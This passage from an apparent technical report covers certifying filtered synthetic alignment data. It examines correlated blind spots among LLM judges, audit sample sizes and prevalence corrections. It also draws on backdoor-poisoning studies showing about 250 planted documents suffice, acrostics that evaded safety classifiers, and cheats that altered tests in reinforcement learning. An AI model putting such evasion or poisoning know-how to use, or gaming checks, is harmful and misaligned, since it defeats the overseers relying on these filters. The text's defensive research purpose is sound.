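Suppose that 5% of examples are flawed and that each of two judges misses 10% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound examples. Their misses have a correlation of 0.39, while their false alarms are independent. Over the whole dataset, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.04, because most errors are false alarms. A developer who relied on that figure would conclude that the judges were almost independent, but both judges would miss the same 4.5% of flaws, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Conversely, judges can share false alarms but miss different flaws. The joint-miss formula therefore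 needs a correlation measured on flawed examples alone, and neither study gives one.

Yang and colleagues' acrostic results come closer, because they concern misses on unsafe answers. The best of the seven classifiers caught 26% of one kind of acrostic and 14% of another, and the worst caught about 1% of each. Even if the classifiers had missed independently at those rates, a panel of all seven would have let through a large share of the acrostics.

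### Flaws that no judge can see

With more than two judges, the correlation between pairs is not enough to determine how many flaws the whole panel misses, because that also depends on why the judges miss the same flaws.

In one account, each flaw has its own chance of being missed by a judge, low for blatant flaws and high for subtle ones, and judges err independently given that chance. Extra judges then keep catching more flaws, but each adds less than the one before. If the chances follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities that vary between cases, this account fits Kohli's results closely. From the average error rate of 32.5% and the correlation of 0.391, it predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on 4.7% of items and all nine right on 28.8%. The observed figures were 5.1% and 29.0%.

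In the other account, a fixed share *s* of flaws lies in a blind spot common to every judge, and judges miss the rest independently, each with probability *v*. A panel of *k* judges then misses

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *v*ᵏ

Adding judges shrinks the last part towards zero but does not change *s*. If every judge misses the same 2% of flaws, recall stays below 98% however large the panel is, which is short of the 98.2% target.

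The table compares the two accounts for judges that each miss 10% of flaws. In the blind-spot column, *s* is 2%, which gives any two judges a correlation of 0.18. The column beside it therefore uses the same correlation.

| Judges | Independent | Varying difficulty, correlation 0.39 | Varying difficulty, correlation 0.18 | 2% blind spot, correlation 0.18 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
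| 2 | 1% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 9 | under 0.001% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 2.0% |

The last two columns are the same for one and two judges but differ for larger panels. Five judges miss eight times as many flaws if they share a blind spot, even though the correlation between each pair of judges is the same in both cases. That correlation, 0.18, is lower than the averages that both Kohli and Hossain et al. report for their main panels, so judges that seem unusually independent can still share a blind spot large enough to keep the panel from meeting the target.

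If flaws merely vary in difficulty, five judges would be barely enough even at a correlation of 0.39. They would miss 1.4% of flaws, and the allowed miss rate is about 1.5% once their false alarms have removed 23% of the sound examples. We can't tell from Kohli's results which account is right for misses. The good fit favours varying difficulty, but the items were sentence pairs that people often disagree about, and nine judges are too few to show whether the last errors would disappear with more judges.

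The correlation between judges' votes can fall even as the panel makes more errors. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of a set of preference pairs, choosing pairs where judges prone to favouring one position had already backed the worse answer. The panel's majority was then wrong on nearly all of the reversed pairs. Yet the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the number of effective votes given by the formula rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so a developer who tracked only effective votes would have thought the panel had improved.

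### Checkers that fail in different places

A checker that works differently might catch what language-model judges miss. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language-model judges on 5,003 judgments that people had also made.

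The two kinds of checker failed in much the same places. Where Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to a language model gained at most 2.7 points of accuracy over the best single judge, and the researchers had to tune the cut-off on the correct answers to get that much. The evidence for mixing the two kinds of checker is therefore weak so far. Part of the overlap may come from the human labels. On most of the graded scales, Jev and all three language models scored the texts lower than people did, which could reflect the raters' unwritten habits.

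Mixing strong and weak judges adds independent votes, but the weak judges' votes are less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of a frontier judge and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. Six frontier judges were worth 1.88 independent votes, and adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.83. The open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time.

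Suppose, for illustration, that each judge has the same error rate on flawed and sound examples. Two frontier judges that each err 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, together let 4.8% of flaws through. Replacing one of them with a judge that errs 34% of the time lowers that to 3.6%, but the pair then rejects 38% of sound examples instead of 11%. If 5% of examples are flawed before filtering, flawed examples make up 0.31% of what the mixed pair keeps and 0.28% of what the frontier pair keeps. The replacement therefore doesn't help unless the developer can adjust the weaker judge to reject much less sound text.

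Rule-based tests are more likely to be independent of model judges, because a program that runs code doesn't rely on a language model's sense of what looks correct. Pombal and colleagues could measure their judges' misses only because such programs supplied the right answers. In *X-Coder*, one simple rule removed the cause of 94% of the wrong test results. A short program that reads the first character of every line would also expose most acrostics, which defeated all seven of Yang and colleagues' classifiers.

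But a rule catches only flaws that someone has thought of and can define exactly. It can't detect, for example, that condensation on the gauges is the wrong explanation for flickering dashboard lights. Rules can also miss flaws they were meant to catch. The cheats in *Countdown-Code* got through because the filter relied on the test they had altered.

People differ from the judges more than any other available checker does, and showing them only the examples on which the judges disagree would reduce their work. Kohli's figures give a rough idea of the benefit. The judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and the majority was wrong on about 250 of those. If reviewers labeled all 681 correctly, the error rate would fall from 28% to 2.9%. The remaining errors would be the 29 items on which all nine judges chose the same wrong label, which make up 9.1% of the items they agreed on. Reviewers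 would have to read about two-thirds of the data, though more accurate judges on an easier task would disagree less often.

Reviewing the examples on which judges disagree helps less when the filter already drops anything a single judge flags, because those examples are out of the training data. Review can restore the sound ones, which lowers the false-positive rate, but it finds none of the flaws that all the judges missed.

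Human reviewers also share some errors. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on these tasks, about twice as many as the nine models.

Finding the flaws that every judge missed requires reading examples that every judge passed. Yang and colleagues did this when they built their reference labels. Three strong models judged each answer, and experts checked 80% of the cases in which all three differed, 40% of those in which two agreed against one, and a random 20% of those in which all three agreed. Only the last group could contain an error that all three models made.

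## How a filter's recall is measured and its output certified

Measuring a filter's recall requires counting both the flawed examples it removes and those it misses. Developers can easily estimate the first count, because flaws are common among removed examples. The second is harder to estimate, because flaws are rare among kept examples and few people look for them there. Suppose a generator writes a million examples, 5% of them flawed, and a filter has a recall of 98.2% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The filter removes 96,600 examples, of which 49,100 are flawed, and keeps 903,400, of which 900 are flawed. Someone who reads a thousand kept examples will find about one flaw on average.

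To certify a filtered set, a developer has to show, at a stated level of confidence, that its residual share is below the tolerated share. This doesn't require knowing the filter's recall, which matters when the developer wants to predict how the filter will perform on a new batch with a different base rate.

### Auditing a random sample of kept examples

The most direct method is to read a random sample of the kept examples and count the flaws. If a sample of *n* has none, it rules out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, just as a test of a model's answers does when it finds no errors. Surgeons use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives 3/*n* as the highest plausible risk after *n* operations without a complication.

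An audit of about 3,000 examples that finds no flaws therefore gives 95% confidence that the residual share is below 0.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.0025%, or one flaw in 40,000, requires about 120,000 examples. At three minutes per example, the first audit takes 150 hours and the second 6,000, about three years of full-time work. Some statisticians use a stricter convention. *single event*, a University of York teaching page, allows only a 2.5% chance of a clean sample when the true share is at the limit, which raises 3/*n* to about 3.7/*n* and the smaller audit to about 3,700 examples.

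A good filter can easily fail an audit that allows no flaws. The filter with 98.2% recall leaves a residual share just under 0.1%, so it would pass the 3,000-example audit only about one time in twenty. A set with a residual share of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, would pass only 55% of the time. Larger audits can allow one or two flaws at the same confidence.

| Flaws allowed in the audit | Examples to read for a 0.1% limit | Examples to read for a 0.0025% limit |
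|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 190,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 252,000 |

The set with a 0.02% residual share would pass the 6,300-example audit about 87% of the time. Reaching that share requires a recall of about 99.6%, so a developer who wants to pass the audit reliably needs a better filter than the odds formula requires. The developer also has to choose a row before reading any examples, because extending a failed audit until it passes raises the chance of certifying a bad set above 5%.

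Estimating recall also requires a sample of the removed examples. If 254 of 500 removed examples are flawed, the filter removed about 49,100 flaws. If a clean audit shows that at most 0.1% of the kept examples are flawed, the filter missed at most about 900, so its recall is at least about 98.2%. A sample of 500 is enough because even if the estimated flaw rate among removed examples were off by four percentage points, this recall bound would change by only about 0.2 points.

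### Sampling discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years in American lawsuits, where each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute. Companies often search millions of files for them with keywords or a trained classifier. Relevant documents correspond to flawed examples, which are what the filter is meant to catch, and the documents the search discards correspond to the kept training examples. Lawyers call the discarded documents the null set and the share of them that is relevant elusion, which corresponds to the residual share.

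In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found it reasonable and proportionate for a drug company to sample its null set after a keyword search, despite the company's objection to the cost. The court reasoned that sampling is the way to learn how many relevant documents a search has missed. The plaintiffs had proposed a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), 2,399 documents are enough for that, and the field became somewhat fixated on the number.

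A margin of two points is far too wide for rare documents, because it amounts to 20,000 documents in a null set of a million. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that samples of this size give only a coarse estimate of recall, with a margin several times larger than lawyers suppose. Such samples can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success. For example, suppose a search finds 10,000 relevant documents and discards a million, and 12 of 2,400 sampled discards are relevant. The estimated elusion is then 0.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.26% to 0.87%. The estimated recall is 67%, with a corresponding interval of 53% to 79%.

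Elusion can also be low when recall is poor. If only 1% of documents are relevant, a search that finds none of them has an elusion of 1%. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, recommends sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected as well as the null set.

Under a 2018 protocol from the same Illinois court, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a company that uses a classifier draws 500 documents that the review marked as relevant, 500 that human reviewers rejected, and 2,000 that the classifier excluded before anyone read them. A lawyer who knows the case then reads all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

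Suppose the three piles contain 100,000, 50,000 and 850,000 documents, and the lawyer finds 450, 25 and 20 relevant ones in the three samples. Scaling each count up to its pile gives 90,000 relevant documents found, 2,500 wrongly rejected and 8,500 never read. The estimated recall is 90,000 / 101,000, or 89%. Each relevant document in the last sample stands for 425 in the pile, so finding a few more or fewer there would change the estimate noticeably.

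Under the order, a recall of 70–80% is consistent with an adequate review, but it also matters whether the missed documents are new or important. Training data needs a much stricter standard. At a 5% base rate, a filter with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate leaves a residual share of 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% limit. Even a clean sample of 2,000 would show only that the share was below 0.15%, which is not enough to establish that it meets the limit.

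Two lessons from legal practice do carry over, and the first is to hide the filter's verdict from the auditor. Grossman and Cormack note that no one can bound the error when reviewers know or can guess how earlier reviewers marked the documents. An auditor who knows that every example passed a filter may expect to find nothing wrong, so the developer should mix examples the filter removed into the audit sample.

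The second is to measure the whole process. Grossman and Cormack describe a keyword search with 70% recall, a classifier with 80% and human reviewers with 75%. A relevant document has to get through all three, so the overall recall is 42%. O'Brien and colleagues also used a filter with two stages, in which a classifier examined only the documents that a word list had flagged. Testing the classifier alone would ignore every hazardous document that the list missed.

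### Sampling by filter score

Kept examples with borderline scores are more likely to be flawed than those with high scores. In stratified sampling, the developer therefore divides the kept examples into bands by score, samples each band separately and scales each band's results up by the band's size.

Suppose the hypothetical judge from the threshold table screens a million generated texts. It keeps 192,100 with a score of 4, of which 2,100 are flawed, and 713,400 with a score of 5, of which 900 are flawed. An auditor who reads 1,500 texts from each band would find about 16 flawed texts in the first and 2 in the second. Pooling the two samples would suggest that 0.6% of the kept texts are flawed, but scaling each count to the size of its band gives the true share of about 0.33%.

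Stratified sampling finds more flaws for the same number of texts read, which helps a developer learn what the filter misses, but it makes the estimate only slightly more precise. Dividing 3,000 readings optimally between the two bands lowers the standard error by about 13%, as much as reading 950 more randomly chosen texts would.

The gain for certification is also small, because 79% of the kept texts are in the top band. Even if the developer knew that the lower band was clean, certifying the whole set at 0.1% would take about 2,360 clean readings from the top band. Flaws that the filter can't detect will often be in that band, because they don't lower a text's score. Skipping the band because of its high scores would mean using the filter's own scores to check the filter.

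### Planting known flaws

Developers can estimate a filter's recall without searching for rare flaws. They mix known flawed examples into the generator's output, run the filter and count how many it removes. Each planted example carries a hidden tag so that developers can delete any the filter misses before training.

Measuring recall with planted flaws takes far fewer examples than an audit. If the filter removes all 165 planted flaws, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall on flaws of that kind is at least 98.2%. A filter with a true recall of 99% would remove all 165 only about 19% of the time, so the developer would plant several hundred and allow a few misses. Showing a recall of at least 99.8% takes about 1,500 planted flaws, even if the filter misses none.

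However, planted flaws may be easier to catch than natural ones. A person or model that deliberately writes a bad example includes flaws it recognises, whereas natural flaws come from a generator that was trying to write good examples, and they may have survived its own revisions. If the same model then acts as judge, it may overlook a flaw for the same reason it made it. Planted examples can also differ from the rest in length, topic or style, which gives the filter another way to detect them.

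Checking the planted examples can make this worse. Some need to be removed because they aren't flawed, as Chang, Mao and Qi's mislabelled customer-service pairs showed. But if reviewers discard every example in which they see no flaw, they also discard those with flaws too subtle for them to notice.

Suppose a filter catches 99% of planted flaws. A fifth of natural flaws are subtler, and it catches only 60% of those, but it catches 99% of the rest. Its recall on natural flaws is then about 91%. If 5% of the examples are flawed before filtering, nearly 0.5% of those that remain are flawed, compared with the 0.06% or so that the planted test suggested. Developers can narrow this gap by planting natural flaws found in earlier audits, or by changing a single claim in a sound answer, but neither method covers kinds of flaw that nobody has noticed yet.

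### Auditors who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the auditor reads every example correctly, but real auditors miss some flaws and flag some sound examples. For an auditor, recall is usually called sensitivity, and one minus the false-positive rate is called specificity.

If an auditor has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 0.1% of the examples in a filtered set are still flawed, the auditor will correctly flag 0.09% of the examples and mistakenly flag another 1.0%, about 1.1% in total. About eleven of every twelve flags will be wrong. In a sample of 3,000, the developer should expect about 33 flags, compared with 30 if the set contained no flaws. Chance alone can move the count by about 11 in either direction.

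The standard correction comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. It is the formula that recovered a base rate from a judge's flags, written here for an audit:

estimated residual share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

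With the figures above it returns (1.089% − 1%) / 0.89, or 0.1%. This is correct only because the developer knows the specificity exactly. If the true specificity were 99.1% and the developer still assumed 99%, the estimate would be slightly negative. If it were 98.9%, the estimate would be 0.21%, about twice the true value.

A second, more careful reading of the flagged examples is more practical. It covers only about 33 examples in a sample of 3,000. If it catches every false alarm, the only remaining errors are the auditor's misses, which the developer can allow for by dividing the sample size by the auditor's sensitivity. At 90% sensitivity, a clean audit for a 0.1% limit takes about 3,330 examples instead of 3,000.

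Human sensitivity may be much lower than that. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently read 80 conversations with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, and both flagged 8 of the same conversations. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed, so the reader who flagged 9 caught at most about 60% of the defects that the pair found. At 60% sensitivity, the clean audit requires 5,000 examples.

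### When the correction fails

The correction needs a judge that does better than chance. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the judge flags flawed and sound examples equally often and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 100%, small errors in the flagged share cause large errors in the estimate. According to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an estimate below zero or above one doesn't fit the assumed sensitivity and specificity.

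When a judge flags nothing, the correction formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic check on the ordering agent passed all 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them.

The cause was mainly a design fault. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check ignored its notes and scores and responded only to crashes and fixed rules. The judge also had no category for errors in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, so it scored 113 of 114 such problems as faults of "brand voice". A filter for training data could have the same fault if a judge describes a flaw in its comments but the pipeline uses only its scores.

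The third failure occurs when the error rates come from a different kind of data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's quality can vary, as measured by Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a *J* of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. The correction multiplies errors by 1/*J*, which is about 5.6 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. In one comparison, using one model's error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

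Filtering makes this failure likely, because the flaws in the kept examples are the ones the filter missed. If the auditor shares some of the filter's blind spots, it will be less sensitive to those flaws than to the ordinary flaws in a test set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly assumes that error rates carry over from one set to another, which it calls plausible but untested. It used a judge to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar, then corrected the results for 65,704 pairs with error rates measured on 164, none of which came from two human reviewers. It measured specificity on only 94 pairs, three of which were wrongly flagged, so the false-positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. That range is too wide for measuring a residual share of 0.1%.

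In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They also compare using human labels to measure the judge's errors and correct its verdicts on a very large set with using the same number of labels to estimate the rate directly. For a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers, their condition for preferring the judge at low rates is roughly that its error rate is below the rate being measured. A judge that is right 99% of the time is therefore worth using only when at least about 1% of examples are flawed. For a residual share of 0.1%, it has to be right about 99.9% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences met the condition for any rate, though one did on an easier benchmark.

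Other methods start from the human labels and use the judge to refine them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the standard correction with methods of this kind, including prediction-powered inference:

estimate = share flawed in the human sample + λ × (share the judge flags in the whole set − share it flags in the human sample)

If the judge flags a larger share of the whole set than of the sample, the sample was probably unusually clean, and the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. It falls to around zero when the judge is useless, leaving only the human estimate. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed much better than the standard correction when judges were weak. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the share of flawed examples in the human sample differs from that in the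 whole set, but a random audit of the kept examples avoids this.

When the human-read sample contains no flaws, the judge doesn't reduce the number of examples people must read. If the judge flags 1% of both the sample and the whole set, the estimated flaw rate is zero, and the developer still needs about 3,000 flawless human-read examples to certify the 0.1% limit.

### Retraining small models

A developer can also measure the harm directly by training small models on unfiltered, filtered and clean versions of the data and comparing their behavior, which is the same comparison used for effect-weighted recall. This needs no estimate of recall, base rate or tolerated share, and it can detect traits that no single example shows.

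The developer has to train several copies of the model on each version of the dataset, because copies trained on the same data also differ. If their rates of bad behaviour have a standard deviation of one percentage point, detecting a one-point difference between two versions takes about 16 copies per version. For three versions of a dataset the size of Kutasov and colleagues' 3 million tokens of advice, this means 48 runs and 144 million training tokens per pass, less than the document set Baines and colleagues used for a single model.

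Smaller effects quickly become impractical to detect, because the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Detecting a tenth of a point takes about 1,600 copies of each version. Runs may vary less when bad behaviour is very rare, but the developer would then need many more test answers from each copy to observe it. Retraining can therefore catch a filter that has failed badly, but it is poor at certifying a low limit. A developer could make it more sensitive by training on only the lowest-scoring kept examples, where the filter has probably left more flaws, though this again misses flawed examples that score well.

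The clean version is also hard to obtain. If the developer makes it with a stricter filter, both versions may contain flaws that neither filter detects, and models trained on them will behave alike for that reason. For small datasets, people can read every example in the clean version, but they miss flaws too.

Small models may also react differently from the model the developer intends to train. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment. Subliminal learning is most consistent between models of the same origin, so a small model from another family might not pick up a trait that the intended model acquires. A small model of the same origin provides better evidence, but it may still be less susceptible.

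The result also depends on when and how the developer tests the models. In *Countdown-Code*, the cheats that the filter missed showed their effect only during reinforcement learning. A useful retraining test therefore has to include any later training the intended model will receive. It also has to use prompts that resemble the kinds of flaw the filter removed.

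## Whether any achievable filter is accurate enough for very large datasets

The 98.2% recall target comes from tolerating a 0.1% share of flawed examples. If harm depends on that share, the target is the same for ten thousand conversations as for a hundred million. If harm depends on the number of flawed examples, the filter must catch a larger fraction of them as the dataset grows, and at some size no achievable filter will be accurate enough.

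### Required recall as the dataset grows

Suppose a model can train on *N* flawed examples before the harm exceeds the limit, however many sound examples surround them. In a filtered set of *K* examples, the tolerated share is then *N*/*K*. When this share is small, the odds formula becomes

largest miss rate ≈ (1 − *q*) × (*N* / *K*) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

where *b* is the base rate and *q* the false-positive rate. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the allowed miss rate to a tenth. The table sets both rates at 5% and compares a tolerated share of 0.1% with a tolerated number of 250, a figure that comes from experiments on data poisoning.

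| Examples kept | Flaws left at a 0.1% share | Recall needed for a 0.1% share | Recall needed for 250 flaws |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 10 | 98.2% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 98.2% | 99.55% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 98.2% | 99.955% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 98.2% | 99.9955% |

The two rules agree at 250,000 examples. The number rule is more lenient below that size and stricter above it. To end up with 10 million examples, a developer has to generate about 11.1 million, of which about 554,000 are flawed. Under the number rule, the filter can miss at most 250 of those, or one in 2,200. For a dataset of 100 million, it can miss at most one in 22,000 flawed examples.

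Panels of judges would struggle to reach even the first of these rates. If misses have a correlation of 0.18, nine judges that each miss 10% of flaws together miss about 0.035%. But if each judge also rejects 5% of the sound examples, independently of the others, the panel discards 37% of the sound text. This lowers the allowed miss rate at 10 million to 0.030%, so the panel narrowly fails. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, nine judges miss about 0.6% of flaws, about twenty times the allowed rate. And if all the judges miss the same 0.1% of flaws, adding more judges can't bring the miss rate below 0.1%, which is still too high.

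### Experiments with a fixed number of planted documents

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models from scratch on text containing a few planted documents. These documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish.

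The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard amount, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which made 72 models in all.

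With 100 planted documents, the backdoor did not reliably form in models of any size, but with 250 it formed in all of them. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of every size also acquired the backdoor after reading similar numbers of planted documents. In a smaller experiment, the researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training updates that include such examples.

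The fine-tuning results are closer to the situation of a developer with synthetic alignment data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples needed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the trigger was meant to make the model switch language, 50 to 90 planted examples gave a success rate above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

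The number of poisoned examples needed grows slightly with the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fitted equations in which it rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of dataset size. By their equation for GPT-3.5 Turbo, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about a sixth. Going to 10 million would add roughly another tenth if the equation still held. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit the same data.

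Since 250 documents were enough to cause the damage, a developer who accepts the number rule should tolerate fewer than that. If the developer tolerates 50, the lowest number that sufficed for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a filter for a dataset of 10 million needs a recall of about 99.99%.

### Why accidental flaws may behave differently

The main objection to using these figures here is that the researchers designed every planted document to teach the same behaviour after the same trigger. A generator's accidental flaws are more varied, and few share a cue that distinctive.

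Ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so adding more of them cannot show the model what to do after seeing it. In the Llama experiment, the researchers always included as many refusals of harmful requests as planted examples of compliance. All the growth to 100,000 came from harmless instructions on other subjects. A larger set of synthetic alignment data, by contrast, contains more good answers to the kinds of question that the flawed examples answer badly.

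Two earlier results suggest that those good answers matter. Paulo and colleagues misaligned a model by training it on about 295 examples of bad career advice and nothing else, while Wang and colleagues measured no misalignment from about 300 flawed examples mixed with 5,700 correct ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and topics differed and the toxic-persona feature had already responded in the mixture.

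There is also direct evidence that some kinds of harm depend on the share of corrupted data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a set share of the training tokens at random and measured how much worse each model predicted clean text than a clean model of the same size and training length. The gap approximately followed a power law, *C* × *ε*ᵃ, where *ε* is the corrupted share. But both *C* and the exponent *a* rose with model size and drifted during training, so the same share did different amounts of harm at different scales. The shares were also larger than those in backdoor studies, and Halder and colleagues caution that the law may not extend to very small ones. These results are weak evidence about a model's conduct, because the harm from random corruption is a loss of fluency.

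Their mathematical model is more useful here because it contains both rules. It is a simplified regression problem in which each example carries information about only one direction. When every direction has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the effect of each flawed one, but a single flawed example can dominate a direction that has only a handful of clean ones. In one setting, the harm is proportional to the flawed share when clean data is plentiful and to the square root of that share when it is sparse. Cutting the share a hundredfold then cuts the harm a hundredfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second.

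If language models behave similarly, the outcome depends on how much sound data covers the same situation as the flaw. The share of flawed examples would matter where sound data is plentiful, and their absolute number would matter where it is scarce. Conditional misalignment fits this account, as does the backdoor experiment, in which no sound examples contain the trigger. The account is untested for accidental flaws, and nobody seems to have held their number fixed while increasing the sound data to millions of examples. Anthropic also says, in its summary of the backdoor study, that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers found harder to instil.

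### The sizes of real datasets

Most synthetic alignment datasets with published sizes are too small for the number rule to be the stricter one. Kutasov and colleagues used sets of at most tens of thousands of conversations or stories. The largest dataset, from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), has 14.9 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI acts well in about half of them and badly in the rest. OpenAI later trained a model on 230,000 of the documents that show good choices.

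For each set, the table shows the recall a filter needs to leave at most 250 flaws, assuming the set was filtered from the output of a generator with a 5% base rate of flaws. The sizes of the advice set and the larger honeypot set are estimates that assume conversations average about 3,000 tokens, as they do in the smaller honeypot set.

| Dataset | Examples | Tokens | Recall needed for 250 flaws |
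|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advice conversations, Kutasov and colleagues | about 1,000 | 3 million | no filter |
| Honeypot transcripts, smaller set | 10,000 | 30 million | 54% |
| Stories about AI characters | 12,000 | 30 million | 62% |
| Honeypot transcripts, larger set | about 28,000 | 85 million | 84% |
| Documents with good choices, OpenAI | 230,000 | 340 million | 98.0% |
| Documents with good choices, Tice and colleagues | about 7.5 million | 5.5 billion | 99.94% |

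A tolerated share of 0.1% requires 98.2% in every row. For the conversation sets this is the stricter of the two rules, so a developer who meets it also meets the other. At 230,000 documents the two rules give nearly the same requirement. Only the last dataset is large enough for the choice of rule to matter much.

The last figure also depends on whether flaws are counted by document or by token. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while those of Tice and colleagues average about 740. If flaws are counted by token, 250 planted documents are equivalent to about 570 of the shorter ones, and the required recall falls to 99.86%. That is still far above any recall measured for a judge on subtle flaws.

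These datasets will probably grow. Kutasov and colleagues found that misalignment fell as they trained on more documents about the constitution, and they expect the trend to continue. A developer who accepts that result has a reason to move from thousands of examples to millions, where the number rule becomes stricter than the share rule.

### The case that ordinary filters are enough

One could conclude from the measured harm that today's filters are already good enough. GPT-4o showed no misalignment on standard questions until at least a quarter of its fine-tuning data was wrong. If the true tolerable share of bad data were near 10%, a generator that produced misconduct in 5% of its samples would need no misconduct filter.

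Tice and colleagues provide similar evidence at a much larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. For one model, they added synthetic documents in which an AI chooses badly, which made up about 1% of the total. They then gave each model descriptions of situations and a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 51% of the time. In scenarios that no synthetic document covered, both chose it 40% of the time. After further training for helpfulness and safety, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one.

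About 7.4 million documents therefore changed the result by at most six points. That is about 30,000 times the number that sufficed for a backdoor, which is good evidence that a small, fixed number of documents does not determine a model's general disposition.

It is weaker evidence that small shares are safe. Each question has two options, so a model choosing at random would score 50%, which is close to both 45% and 51%. The web text also contained a lot about AI before anyone added to it. A keyword filter for text about AI and hostile non-human characters flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The extra 1% may have had little effect because the ordinary text had already caused most of the harm.

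The results from GPT-4o hold only for prompts that don't resemble the flaws, and a developer usually can't guarantee that users will send only such prompts. Under the coding template, Dubiński and colleagues still got misaligned answers from models trained on data containing 5% insecure code, the same as the base rate in the worked case before filtering.

### The case that no filter is enough

A pessimist could argue that some flaws are not diluted, even if most are. Suppose one generated example in 100,000 belongs to a category where the generator always makes the same error and the judges never notice it, so the filter catches none of these examples. A set of 10 million then contains about 100 of them, and a set of 100 million contains about 1,000. The number rule is most plausible here because the category has no sound examples to oppose the flawed ones, and growing the dataset is enough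 to take the number of flawed examples past 250.

The developer would also have trouble checking whether the filter was accurate enough. To certify that at most 250 flaws remain among 100 million examples, auditors would have to read about 1.2 million kept examples and find no flaws. At three minutes each, that would take 60,000 hours. Even then, the audit would cover only the kinds of flaw that auditors can recognise. Auditing individual examples would not detect traits passed on by subliminal learning.

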